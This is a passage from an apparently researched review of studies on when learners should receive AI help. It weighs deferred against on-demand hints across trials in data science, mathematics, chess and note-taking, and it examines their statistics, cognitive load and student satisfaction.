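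Some evidence suggests that students can learn from an AI's mistakes. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 252 people solved 12 mathematics problems with AI feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong, or with no feedback. The groups whose feedback was always correct or always wrong both improved more between the first and final tests than the group with no feedback. The group whose feedback was always wrong was also more confused and took longer. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

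People whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly more than those without feedback. This might be due to chance, or feedback that is always wrong may be easier to distrust than feedback that is often right. The mixed condition is also more like a real AI tutor than the always-wrong condition is. The tests reused the same questions, so the gains may not carry over to new problems. But Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues also found in *Math Education with Large Language Models* that people learned something from incorrect AI explanations, though less than from correct ones.

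In Steinbach and colleagues' trial, people who knew more mathematics at the start were better at recognising wrong feedback. A first attempt can make students use what they know, but it can't fill gaps in that knowledge. Deferral may therefore protect beginners least, even though they are the most likely to believe a wrong hint.

### What changes when the AI is usually right

In 2025, language models still made mistakes when marking students' work. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in AI feedback on a mock statistics exam, including wrong explanations of statistical concepts. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that models that solved maths problems well still struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger and would probably notice an unwanted `round` in a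 three-line function. A course that uses a small, cheap model will benefit less from this progress.

A more accurate AI gives students fewer mistakes to copy, but they may also become worse at catching the remaining ones because they learn to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. All the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much this contributed to their later errors.

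Even so, a more accurate AI can lead to better work overall. Suppose 40% of an AI's hints leave out a mistake, and students catch half of these omissions. Then 20% of the final hints are incomplete. If only 4% of a better AI's hints leave out a mistake, the final hints will be more complete even if students catch none of the omissions.

Deferral can also add less to the quality of students' work when the AI is more accurate. In Yan's experiment, answering first raised the share of fully correct answers by 16 percentage points when the advice was wrong, and lowered it by an insignificant one point when the advice was right. These figures imply an overall gain of about eight points if the AI is wrong half the time, and no gain if it is wrong one time in twenty. The benefit with the more accurate AI might be larger than this, because people would probably trust it more and need more protection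 from its rare mistakes.

This calculation covers only the quality of the answers. A student who copies a complete and accurate hint still misses the debugging practice, and copying is more likely to succeed when the AI is good. So with a very accurate AI, the main reason to require a first attempt is what the student might learn from making it.

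## What does deferral cost in time, mental effort and satisfaction?

In the hint-writing trial, students who had to write a draft before seeing the AI's hint spent more than twice as long on the first exercise as the other groups. A week later, most of that difference had gone. These students were also somewhat less positive about the exercise. Singh and colleagues didn't measure mental effort, so it isn't clear how much harder the students had to think.

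### The extra time mostly disappeared within a week

Singh and colleagues recorded how long each student spent on the whole activity:

| Median time | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 11.1 min | 10.1 min |
| On-demand | 11.6 min | 10.3 min |
| Deferred | 27.7 min | 12.7 min |

Medians suit these figures because some students took far longer than the rest. A quarter of the deferred group spent more than 50 minutes on the first exercise. The difference between the three groups was statistically significant in the first week (p = 0.02) but not in the second (p = 0.35).

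Singh and colleagues see the long first session as a sign of deeper engagement. They argue that writing two hints should take about twice as long as writing one, and the deferred students took longer than that. But twice the median for students without AI is about 22 minutes, and the deferred students took only five or six minutes more. They also had to read an AI hint of nearly 700 characters and compare it with their own, which could easily fill that time. They didn't use the extra time to write longer hints either. Their final versions averaged 305 characters in the first week, compared with 450 for students without AI.

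The drop to 12.7 minutes may have occurred because students lost interest once the format was familiar, or because they got faster with practice. They may also have realised that the AI's hint would appear whatever they wrote, and typed a token first draft to get to it. If practice explains the drop, deferral adds a lot of time only on first use. But if students were typing token drafts, they had stopped making the serious attempt that deferral is meant to protect.

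The recorded times can't separate these explanations, because they don't show how long students worked before the AI's hint appeared. The other two groups got only about a minute faster, so easier programs in the second week probably don't explain the drop. Hints became about a fifth shorter in all three groups, which may mean everyone tried a little less hard. A few more deferred students left their draft unchanged in the second week, so skipping the revision may account for a little of the time saved. If first drafts were also much shorter and vaguer in the second week, that would suggest token attempts.

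Singh and colleagues analysed the quality of both weeks' hints together, so we can't tell whether the deferred group still wrote better hints in the second week. If it did, the improvement took only two or three extra minutes. The second-week times are also uncertain, because the published range for the middle half of the deferred group matches the range for students without AI to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

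### How researchers measure mental effort

Singh and colleagues write that requiring deferred students to read the AI's hint and compare it with their own "likely increased the cognitive load" on them. They inferred this from the study's design. Time on task is a poor measure of cognitive load, because a student who spends half an hour on an exercise may concentrate less than one who spends ten minutes.

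Deferral could fail if it puts too much mental load on learners. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) summarises Kapur's view that the benefits of struggling with a problem first outweigh the extra load, unless the load becomes so heavy that learners give up.

Researchers usually measure mental effort with a questionnaire. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people finish a task and then rate six aspects of it, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The questionnaire is cheap and quick, but people answer from memory, and a high score doesn't show whether the effort was useful.

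Some education researchers ask students about three kinds of mental load. For the chickenpox function, intrinsic load comes from the problem itself, such as working out which children belong in the denominator. Extraneous load comes from how a course presents the problem, such as through a long, repetitive AI hint. Germane load is the effort that builds understanding, such as explaining to oneself why the wrong denominator gives 0.05. A good deferred exercise would add germane load without adding much extraneous load, but students may find it hard to tell the two apart in a questionnaire.

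Researchers can also measure mental effort by giving people a simple second task and seeing how much attention they have left for it. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students read short Java programs, with or without Google's Gemini. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. Students concentrating hard on the code tend to press later.

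Students' reaction times were 11.2% longer when they had AI, even after White and colleagues removed periods of typing. Their reactions were still 6.9% slower during the later quiz, which they took without AI. Yet their ratings of mental workload on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly (p = 0.18), and their quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 after working with AI and 3.23 after working without it.

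White and colleagues conclude that students didn't notice the extra effort. They may be right, but the questionnaire was a much less sensitive test, because it produced only six ratings per student, while the reaction-time analysis used 8,048 button presses. The slower reactions also don't establish whether the extra effort was useful. Some of it may have come from switching between the code and the chatbot, and some from checking the AI's explanation.

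Other studies have found mixed results on whether AI makes programming feel easier. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students without AI reported more mental effort on two of three tasks and later remembered more of the content. A review, *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), describes several studies that found no overall difference in workload. The review suggests that results vary because the studies differ in their measures, tasks and participants' expertise.

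All of these studies compared AI with no AI, so they don't show whether attempting a task first is harder than getting help on demand. Deferral might reduce the mental load at any one moment, though the total effort could still be greater. A student with on-demand help may have to think about the code, a half-written draft and the AI's hint at once, while a deferred student works through the code before the hint appears. Researchers could test this by measuring reaction times separately before and after the hint.

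The closest experiment on the timing of help that also measured workload used puzzles. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people tried to free a car trapped among other cars on a grid. One group could press a button to have a search algorithm make the next few moves, a second got those moves automatically after being idle for a period they had chosen, and a third had no help. On a seven-point scale, they rated the time pressure at 5.4 with the button, 5.5 with automatic help and 4.5 with no help. The overall difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and comparisons between pairs of groups found no significant differences.

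That result is weak evidence about deferral in a course. The people with the timer were idle for about seven seconds on average before help arrived, and they didn't have to attempt anything first. Every second also took a cent off the $3 budget for each puzzle, and their bonus depended on what was left, which would have made any wait more stressful.

In a much larger timing experiment, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied when 393 people could use a chatbot while writing an essay from a set of documents, but did not include workload among their main measures. The timing affected how well people performed but made little difference to how they rated their own critical thinking. The best direct evidence that early attempts feel harder is still the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people rated cognitive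 forcing as more complex, although that rating also covered designs that required no attempt.

### The keenest students missed the most mistakes

After both hint-writing exercises, students rated statements about them on a five-point scale. Most students in every group found the exercises useful for practising debugging and said they would do similar ones in a future course. Students without AI were the keenest to do more, followed by the on-demand group. The group without AI also valued the debugging practice most, even though their hints were the most likely to miss every mistake.

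Students without AI may have been so positive partly because they didn't know what they had missed. They got no feedback on their hints, so a student who overlooked the wrong denominator could finish the exercise thinking it had gone well. A deferred student might write the same draft and then immediately see an AI hint that explained the denominator. This would help the student write a better hint but might make the exercise less enjoyable.

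Singh and colleagues suggest that the deferred design was less popular because it was unfamiliar and more complicated, and because students often prefer to minimise effort. Fewer students in the deferred group thought the exercise helped them practise data manipulation, perhaps because they focused more on judging the AI's hint. Some objections were unrelated to timing. For example, a few students wrongly suspected that the course was collecting data to train language models.

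The survey doesn't show which design students would choose, since each student had tried only one. Singh and colleagues report no statistical tests of the differences between groups, and the deferred group had fewer than 30 students. The researchers expect students would be more positive today because AI is now more familiar in education.

### Writing a reflection before an AI hint

Christopher Brooks worked on the hint-writing trial and on two others that put a smaller obstacle in front of AI help. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) studied an online data-science course at Michigan. Students who got stuck on an assignment could click a button for a GPT-4 hint about their own code.

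In the first trial, in May 2024, one group saw a short reflection question before each hint, such as which step they were stuck on, which course topics were relevant, or whether they could try another approach. A second group got a similar question after reading and rating the hint, and a third group got no question. Students could leave the answer blank, so this was much less strict than an attempt gate.

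| First trial | Question before hint | Question after hint | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who completed an interaction | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Questions answered | 67% | 38% | |
| Hints rated helpful | 54% | 54–61% | 61% |
| Next submission correct | 23.1% | 18.8% | 22.0% |

Students answered the question much more often when it came before the hint (p = 0.003). Their answers were also more detailed. One student, for example, considered replacing a pivot table with pandas' `groupby` function. Of the 18 answers students wrote after a hint, 11 mostly judged the hint itself, with comments such as "hint was not relevant". Even before the hint, fewer than one in ten answers explained why a problem mattered or what knowledge would help solve it.

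The difference between 54% and 61% in hint ratings could easily be due to chance (p = 0.796 across the three groups). Students answered most often, 81% of the time, when asked to plan their next steps before the hint, but they rated only 44% of those hints helpful. When asked about alternative approaches, students answered 58% of the time and rated 67% of the hints helpful. Choi and colleagues had too few answers to test these differences.

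In the second trial, in August 2024, every student got a question before the hint. Students with the "open" version were asked only what the bug might be, while those with the "directed" version were also asked how it affected the program and how they might fix it. Students with the directed version suggested a fix more often (p = 0.002), which is unsurprising because only they were asked for one, but they were no more likely to explain why the error occurred.

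Students with the directed question were also less satisfied with the hints, and this time the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017). That p-value is probably too small, because the test treated 381 ratings as independent although they came from at most 64 students. A few frequent users who disliked the hints could have had a large effect. The first trial's result for how often students answered has the same problem.

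The two groups may also have received different hints. In the second trial, Choi and colleagues included each student's reflection in the GPT-4 prompt so that the hint would address the right problem. A student who had already suggested a fix might then get a hint that repeated it and rate the hint as unhelpful. The low rating would then reflect how little the hint added, and might have nothing to do with the effort of writing the reflection.

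Neither trial found that reflection changed immediate performance. In the first, students' next submissions were correct about equally often in each group (p = 0.861), and the second trial found no difference either (p = 0.769). But each group in the first trial made only about 50 hint requests, so the data are compatible with a true difference of 15 percentage points, in either direction, between the before-hint group and students who got no question. The trials also didn't measure long-term learning.

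Choi and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between reflection quality and satisfaction, because in each of their comparisons the condition with better reflections had lower satisfaction. They attribute this to mental effort, and cite an earlier study in which cognitive load accounted for about 25% of the variation in students' satisfaction with online learning. However, they didn't measure effort, and only one of their differences in satisfaction was statistically significant.

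Reflection might also make students better judges of the hints. In the first trial, GPT-4 didn't see the reflections, and some hints didn't address the problem the student had described. A student who has just written that the pivot table is causing trouble will probably notice if the hint is about something else, while one who clicked straight through to the hint might accept it as helpful.

### The easiest notes led to the lowest scores

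In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people took notes on three short lecture videos about language models, with a different kind of AI help for each. For one video, the AI provided structured notes every minute or two. For another, it summarised each point as the lecturer finished it, and for the third, it provided only a transcript. Participants could copy any of this into their own notes. Because they tried all three designs, their preferences are more informative than those of people who tried only one.

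| | Structured notes | Short summaries | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average test score, without notes | 10.3 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Overall mental effort (1–9) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Agreed that reading the AI's text helped them understand (1–7) | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

People scored significantly higher with the summaries than with either alternative. They scored lowest with the structured notes, although they rated those notes the most helpful for understanding. Even when they could look at their notes and revise their answers, they averaged 12.1 with the structured notes and 15.3 with the summaries.

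Chen, Ruan and colleagues used separate questions about the three kinds of cognitive load instead of NASA-TLX to distinguish useful effort from wasted effort. Overall effort didn't differ significantly (p = 0.197), but people found the transcript harder to read and use. One question about germane load (useful effort) asked people whether the AI's text had improved their understanding. Ratings were highest for the design with the lowest test scores, so the question seems to have measured how much people thought they had learned. Questionnaires about useful effort may therefore have the same weakness as satisfaction surveys.

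The participants preferred the structured notes, mainly because they were easy to use. But their ratings of the structured notes and the summaries didn't differ significantly on questions such as quality and willingness to use them again. A design that leaves people some work to do may therefore be only slightly less popular. This experiment varied the amount and form of help, so it doesn't show whether making people wait for help would also have little effect on popularity.

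A larger school trial found a similar mismatch between preference and learning. In *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts and took a test three days later. They remembered and understood more after taking notes, with or without a language model, than after using the model alone. Yet most preferred using the model to taking notes and thought it was more helpful.

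### What a low rating can tell a course designer

Course designers should have students rate the exercise and the AI's hints separately, because a student can value the exercise and still think a hint was useless. The survey by Singh and colleagues covered a whole exercise, while Choi and colleagues asked whether a particular hint had helped. With only one question about satisfaction, designers can't tell whether to change the exercise or improve the hints.

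Low ratings are poor evidence that students learned less, so a course that dropped deferral because students preferred on-demand help might be giving up the better exercise. But an unpopular exercise doesn't necessarily work, because extra effort is worthwhile only if students spend it on something that helps them learn. In the note-taking experiment, people rated the transcript lower than the structured notes and found it harder to use, but they learned less from it than from the summaries.

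Ratings matter more when students can choose whether to take part. Nearly everyone completed the hint-writing exercises, but each was worth 5% of the course grade. In the first trial by Choi and colleagues, where the hints were optional, only 34 of the 74 students activated the hint system. In the second, where the hint button was visible from the start, 98 of 102 students activated it. Students who dislike a course's tool can also open an ordinary chatbot that doesn't make them wait.

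Students' comments are often more useful than their ratings. If students say the AI's hint dealt with the wrong bug, the course needs better hints. If they think the course is collecting training data, the instructor can explain what happens to their work. If comparing two long hints is tiring, a shorter AI hint may be enough. The course can make any of these changes and still ask for a first attempt. But if many students say they don't know how to begin, the course may need to help them before they write a draft.

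## Do learners do better on later unaided tests when they try first?

In a mathematics experiment and a 12-week chess trial, learners did better on unaided tests if they had to try before seeing the answer. In the data-science trial, students with deferred help scored higher on the final test than those with on-demand help, but that comparison included 35 students and the gap could easily be due to chance. The three studies compared deferral with different alternatives, so it is harder to say what a programming course would gain.

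### Too few data-science students took the final test

Singh and colleagues tested their students at the start and end of the course. The first test had ten multiple-choice questions on introductory Python. The final test had six on data manipulation, with an emphasis on debugging. Two had one right answer and were worth one point each, while the other four had several right answers and were worth two points each. Singh and colleagues compared the final scores of students who had started at a similar level, because the tests covered different skills and the difference between a student's two scores wouldn't measure progress.

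| | No assistance | On-demand | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who took the first test | 30 | 39 | 28 |
| Students who took the final test | 20 | 27 | 15 |
| Students in the analysis | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Average on the first test (out of 10) | 7.80 | 7.55 | 7.60 |
| Average on the final test (out of 10) | 5.70 | 4.75 | 5.67 |

The differences on the final test were not statistically significant (p = 0.18). If all three designs had the same effect on learning, differences at least this large would occur in about 18% of trials like this one.

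Thirty-five students are missing from the final test results because a misprint in the syllabus led some students to think the compulsory test was optional. Those who took it may have been keener than the rest, and only 54% of the deferred group took it, compared with 67% of the group without AI and 69% of the on-demand group. If the weaker students in the deferred group skipped it, that group's average is too high. But the difference in turnout could be due to chance, and nobody knows how the missing students would have scored.

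Singh and colleagues then left out seven more students. Among the students who took both tests, the on-demand group had the lowest average on the first test (p = 0.09), so a low final score might only have reflected a weaker start. The researchers therefore used propensity score matching, which selects members of one group whose backgrounds resemble those of another. They kept the 20 on-demand students whose first scores were closest to the other groups' averages, and the three groups' starting scores then barely differed (p = 0.82).

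Matching students on their first test scores made the comparison fairer, but it excluded seven of the 62 students. It could also only balance the groups on what that test measured, which was introductory Python, and not on other differences such as how hard students worked. A statistical model that adjusted for the first score could have included everyone. The published final scores cover only the matched students, so readers can't check how much the result depends on the seven who were dropped.

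### What 15 students against 20 could have detected

Final scores varied a lot within each group, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. With groups of 15 and 20 students, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 1.7 points or more. That would be almost a whole standard deviation, far more than most teaching methods achieve.

The deferred group scored 0.92 points higher than the on-demand group. If that were the true difference, a trial this size would detect it only about three times in ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 2.1 points, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit from deferral or a small loss. A trial would need about 60 students per group to detect a difference of 0.92 points reliably, and about 120 per group to detect one of 0.36 standard deviations, the average benefit of productive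 failure for conceptual understanding.

The difference between the deferred students and those without AI is just as uncertain, with a confidence interval from about −1.2 to 1.2 points. Their near-identical scores, 5.67 and 5.70, therefore don't show that the two designs teach equally well.

There was also little reason to expect a large effect. Singh and colleagues point out that hint-writing was a small part of the course. Students did two of these exercises, while all three groups also completed weekly programming assignments that presumably taught them far more about data manipulation. Any effect of using one version of a short exercise rather than another would have been hard to detect on the final test, given everything else the students had learned.

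If a larger trial found the same averages, on-demand help would have lowered students' test scores by almost a point, while deferred help would have avoided that loss but not raised scores above those of students who worked without AI. An instructor whose students already use AI would then have a good reason to make them write their own hints before seeing the AI's. But an instructor whose students now write hints without AI couldn't expect adding it to raise test scores, though the hints would probably improve.

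### Seeing the answer before or after a mathematics problem

In the much larger mathematics experiment, Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,200 people to different kinds of help with practice problems, then gave everyone new problems to solve unaided. They registered their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They posted the work in 2023 and published it in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI in education.

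EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, from a company that sells educational software, describes the procedure in more detail. Participants from Mechanical Turk each did two practice problems modelled on the SAT (an American college admissions test), played a game for one minute, and then answered two test problems. All the problems were multiple-choice and came in four types, such as finding the average speed of a journey in several parts or finding a missing measurement from an average.

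Three of the six groups had to try each practice problem before they saw the correct answer, and the other three saw the answer first. In each set of three, one group got only the answer, another also got a standard explanation from GPT-4, and the third got a GPT-4 explanation based on a more detailed prompt.

The detailed prompt told GPT-4 to use methods that people could remember. For example, a student could find two numbers that add up to 20 and differ by 6 by solving two equations. The prompt instead recommended starting with half the sum, 10, then adding and subtracting half the difference, 3, to get 13 and 7. It also told GPT-4 to end with a short summary to help the learner remember the method.

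People who tried first did better on the test with all three kinds of help. EdTech Evolved reports that the accuracy of those who then got an explanation was more than 10% higher than that of people who saw the answer first. About 400 people tried first and then got an explanation, while the data-science analysis had only 15 students who tried first.

Trying first helped even when people then saw only the answer, without an AI explanation, which fits older research on pretesting. Kumar and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw the AI's output before trying the problem also learned more from an explanation than from the answer alone. This gives some support to the view that beginners can learn from the solution to a problem they haven't tried, although people learned less in that order than when they tried first.

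The explanations seem to have worked by teaching people a method. According to EdTech Evolved, 51% of those who saw the standard explanations used the same strategies on the test, as did 47% of those who saw the customised ones. Of those who saw only answers, 72% guessed or used some other strategy. In a talk printed with the paper's abstract, Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, calls the evidence for the customised prompt only "directional". The order in which people saw the help mattered more than how carefully the prompt was written.

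People who got explanations also felt they had learned more and found the test problems easier. Their impressions matched their scores, unlike those of the note-takers who rated structured notes most helpful but learned least from them.

### How far the mathematics result reaches

Kumar and colleagues compared deferral with showing students the answer first, so their experiment doesn't show how deferral compares with on-demand help. Students who know the answer have very little left to do on a practice problem. A student with a help button might work for several minutes before pressing it, and would then get much of the benefit of an attempt. Deferral's advantage over on-demand help would therefore probably be smaller than the advantage found in the experiment.

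The test also came only about a minute after practice. People might forget a method by the next day, so the advantage may not last. The Decoder's *From AI to A+* lists the short time span among the study's limits, along with the multiple-choice format and the lack of a group that read ordinary textbook explanations. Kumar and colleagues suspected that some participants could pick the right option without learning the mathematics. Random assignment should have spread such people evenly across the groups, so they wouldn't explain a difference between groups, though they would make one harder to see.

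In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave some participants explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These people learned less than those who got correct explanations but more than those who saw only the right answer.

This could happen when an explanation has the right method but an arithmetic error. Suppose four measurements average 80, and three of them are 70, 85 and 90. The four must total 320, which is 80 times 4. The three known measurements add up to 245, so the fourth is 320 minus 245, or 75. An explanation with a subtraction error that gives 65 still shows the learner what to multiply and subtract. An explanation with the wrong method, such as averaging the three known measurements, would probably do more damage. Kumar and colleagues say only that "certain types of errors" may be less harmful than people had thought.

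Steinbach and colleagues also found gains from faulty feedback, but they did not test people on new questions. Kumar and colleagues did, which makes it more likely that their participants had learned a method.

This is mildly reassuring for courses that show AI explanations after an attempt, since an occasional error needn't ruin the exercise. It is less relevant to the mistakes that GPT-4's hints left out in the data-science trial. If a hint about the chickenpox function never mentions rounding, the student doesn't have even a flawed explanation of rounding to learn from.

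### Chess students learned less when they had a help button

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, reports the longest of the three studies, which was on chess. Both Bastanis also worked on the school mathematics trial of GPT Base and GPT Tutor.

Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and that about half were 18 or younger. They practised at home for 12 weeks on a platform built for the study, and their coaches reminded them to play. They received $10 for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

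*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's web page, shows what the students saw. They played against a chess engine set to their level. At important positions, the platform alerted them that there was a best move to find, without showing it. After the student moved, the platform either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed it and explained why it mattered.

All the students got these alerts and this feedback. The researchers randomly gave one of the two groups an extra button that students could press at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

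After 12 weeks, students without the button had improved by 64% and students with it by 30%. If both groups had started with a score of 100, they would have finished at 164 and 130, so the students without the button gained more than twice as much but didn't end up playing twice as well.

### Why the chess trial is a test of deferral

Poulidis and his co-authors call the group without the button "system-regulated", meaning the platform decided when to help. In practice, these students always had to choose a move before they could see the best one, which is an attempt gate. The full sequence of attempt, correct answer and explanation is close to what the try-first groups got in the mathematics experiment.

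The chess alert gives students limited help before their attempt. It signals that the position deserves careful thought, but students still have to find the move themselves. Students in the hint-writing exercise started with similar information, because they knew the program was faulty. They also had a correct program to compare it with, so they had much more help than a chess alert provides.

The button made this assistance available on demand. Students who had it could still think first and use the feedback afterwards, as the others did, but they could also skip the thinking.

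In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, the researchers' own account, the only difference between the two groups was that the students who learned less also had a button for requesting help. PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* gives a different impression by contrasting guidance "delivered at predetermined intervals" with help on request, as if each group had its own kind of help.

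The trial therefore didn't vary timing alone. Students with the button could press it in any position, including the many in which the other group would never have seen the best move, even after playing, so they saw more solutions as well as earlier ones. The result is good evidence that adding an on-demand answer to a deferred design can harm learning. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if both groups saw the same solutions at different times.

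### What students did with the button

INSEAD Knowledge reports that students used the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. By then, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, they were asking for the best move every three or four moves.

The button did improve students' play while they had it. Students who could use it to look up the answer started out well ahead in training games, but those who chose every move themselves kept improving and had caught up by the end. The early training games alone would have suggested that the button was helping.

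Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. Less practice could explain part of their smaller improvement. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, the drop in games would have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%. The actual gain was 30%, so on this rough assumption, lost practice accounts for a little under half of the 34-point difference. The lost practice would still be an effect of the button, but a course might be able to prevent it by requiring a fixed number of exercises.

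The rest of the gap probably came from how students used the button within a game. Poulidis and his co-authors found that asking for help did the most harm in positions that were difficult for the student but within reach, and made little difference in very easy or very hard ones. This is consistent with the benefit coming from working out a move that the student is capable of finding. But this finding is less secure than the comparison between the randomly assigned groups, because the students chose when to press the button, and those who asked in positions within their reach may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

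More skilled players lost no less from having the help button than weaker players did. Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, which the researchers took as a sign of motivation, lost much less, but they still learned less than similar students without the button. Motivated students in a programming course may also cope better with on-demand help. However, everyone in this trial had chosen to join a chess club, while many students take a programming course because they have to.

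Students knew that they were relying on the button too much. When the researchers asked which kind of training they would want in future, 40% of the button group chose to have no tips at all, which was the group's most common choice. Glessmer suggests that these students wanted to avoid the temptation. Some may also just have disliked alerts interrupting them. Unlike many students in the studies of satisfaction, those in this trial didn't clearly prefer the easier design.

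### The difference lasted, but there was no random group without AI

Follow-up tests weeks after training still showed a gap between the two groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This makes the chess result much stronger evidence about learning than a result from a test taken a minute after practice. If students with the button had only needed time to get used to playing without it, the gap should have shrunk or disappeared.

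Glessmer notes that both groups also improved more than club members who hadn't taken part. So on-demand help may have been better than no platform, even though it was worse than the deferred design. However, participants weren't randomly chosen from the club, and people who sign up for 12 weeks of training are likely to be keener than those who don't. The non-participants also had no extra practice games, payment or leaderboard, so the comparison can't show whether the AI's feedback added anything to ordinary practice.

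The researchers chose chess partly because the technology is stable. Hamsa Bastani explains that long-term effects are hard to study with ChatGPT because the models keep changing. Chess engines have also been much better than club players for decades, so a student who pressed the button could trust the move. The trial is therefore useful evidence about learning with an AI that is almost always right. Students who had to try first learned more, even though their attempts could do little to protect them from bad advice, because the engine rarely gave any.

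### The three studies side by side

| | Data science | Mathematics | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| What learners saw only after trying | The AI's hint | The answer, with or without an AI explanation | The best move and an explanation |
| What the other learners had | The hint on demand, or no AI | The same help before trying | The same feedback, plus the best move on demand |
| Amount of practice | Two exercises | Two problems | 12 weeks of games |
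| Unaided test | Six questions on data manipulation | Two new problems of a similar kind | Chess without AI help |
| Time before the test | Until the end of the course | About one minute | After the 12 weeks, and again weeks later |
| Result for those who tried first | 0.92 points above on-demand, not significant | Higher scores with all three kinds of help | A gain of 64% instead of 30% |

The data-science trial withheld the least from learners who tried first. They could see the correct program from the start and waited only for the AI's explanation of the mistake. In the chess and mathematics studies, learners who tried first had to work without the solution. If most of the benefit comes from having to find a solution, the data-science trial's hint-writing exercise should show a smaller effect than chess or mathematics, regardless of sample size.

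The tests also differed in how closely they matched the practice. The mathematics participants could reuse a method on a problem of the same type a minute later, and the chess students were tested on the game they had been practising. A data-science student who learned from the chickenpox function to check the denominator would get credit for it on the final test only if one of the six questions involved a similar mistake.

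None of the three studies shows clearly whether deferred AI help is better than no AI help. In the data-science study, scores were almost the same under both conditions, with wide uncertainty, and the chess trial did not randomly assign anyone to work without AI. The mathematics experiment comes closest, because people who tried first learned more when they then got an AI explanation than when they saw only the answer. But even the answer alone gave them feedback on their attempt, which a student working alone may not get.

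### What a programming course can take from chess and mathematics

The chess result should apply best to exercises where an AI can do exactly what the exam tests. If a chatbot debugs every function during the course and students must debug functions in the exam, they lose the same kind of practice as the chess students who asked for the best move. Current models can find the mistakes in many introductory exercises, so students have as much reason to trust the answer as the chess players did.

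Failing tests in programming courses are something like the chess alerts, because students learn from them that their code is wrong but not how to fix it. The chess students with alerts and later feedback made large gains, so there is no reason to think a deferred design has to hide this kind of information. But the trial doesn't show that the alerts themselves helped, because both groups had them.

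A bigger problem is that the chess trial can't answer the objection from cognitive load theory that novices should see a worked solution first. Everyone in the trial had trained for at least a year and could make a reasonable attempt in any position, if only by choosing a legal move. A student in the second week of a programming course may have no idea what to type into an empty file. INSEAD Knowledge describes over-reliance among "beginners and advanced players", but even the weakest of these players knew chess far better than a new programmer knows Python.

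An attempt also takes much less time in chess than in programming. A chess player makes dozens of moves in a game and can get feedback on an important one almost at once, so a bad attempt wastes little time and another chance soon follows. A programming student may spend twenty minutes on one function before getting any help. The chess trial is therefore more direct evidence for using many short attempts with quick feedback than for using a single long one.

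The trial supports a timed delay even less. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints per session. Both might reduce casual use of a help button, but the trial tested neither, and the group that did well had to make a move, however long that took. The economics experiment, in which the tutor became available after ten minutes, is better evidence on the effect of waiting.

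The most direct evidence from programming is still the experiment by Giebl and colleagues, in which students who tried the task before searching Google did somewhat better on a test soon afterwards. The students got help from a web page rather than an AI, but the result agrees with those from mathematics and chess.

*HelpCoach* (2026), a newer study, has the same weakness as the data-science trial. It describes a tool that guides people towards more targeted requests for AI help while they solve a problem. Knowledge test scores rose by an average of 1.9 points with the tool and 1.2 without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174; rough 95% confidence interval −0.3 to 1.7 points). The paper presents this result under the statement that the tool "improved knowledge retention". People who used the tool did improve, but the study did not demonstrate that they improved more than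 people who didn't. One participant said that with ChatGPT they "would have just pasted the whole code". This is a believable account of how the tool changed their behaviour, but the test results do not yet show that the change helped them learn more.

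## When is waiting for AI help worse than having it from the start?

Waiting does most harm when people are short of time. In an essay experiment with a ten-minute limit, people who got a chatbot only near the end wrote worse essays than those who had it from the start. With thirty minutes, those who got it late did better, though the differences were less certain. In a trial with an economics text, waiting also led to worse results: students who had an AI tutor throughout scored somewhat higher than those who had to read alone for the first ten minutes. In both experiments, learners got help at a fixed time whether or not they had tried anything, so neither directly tests requiring students to make an attempt first.

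### An AI tutor that arrives after ten minutes

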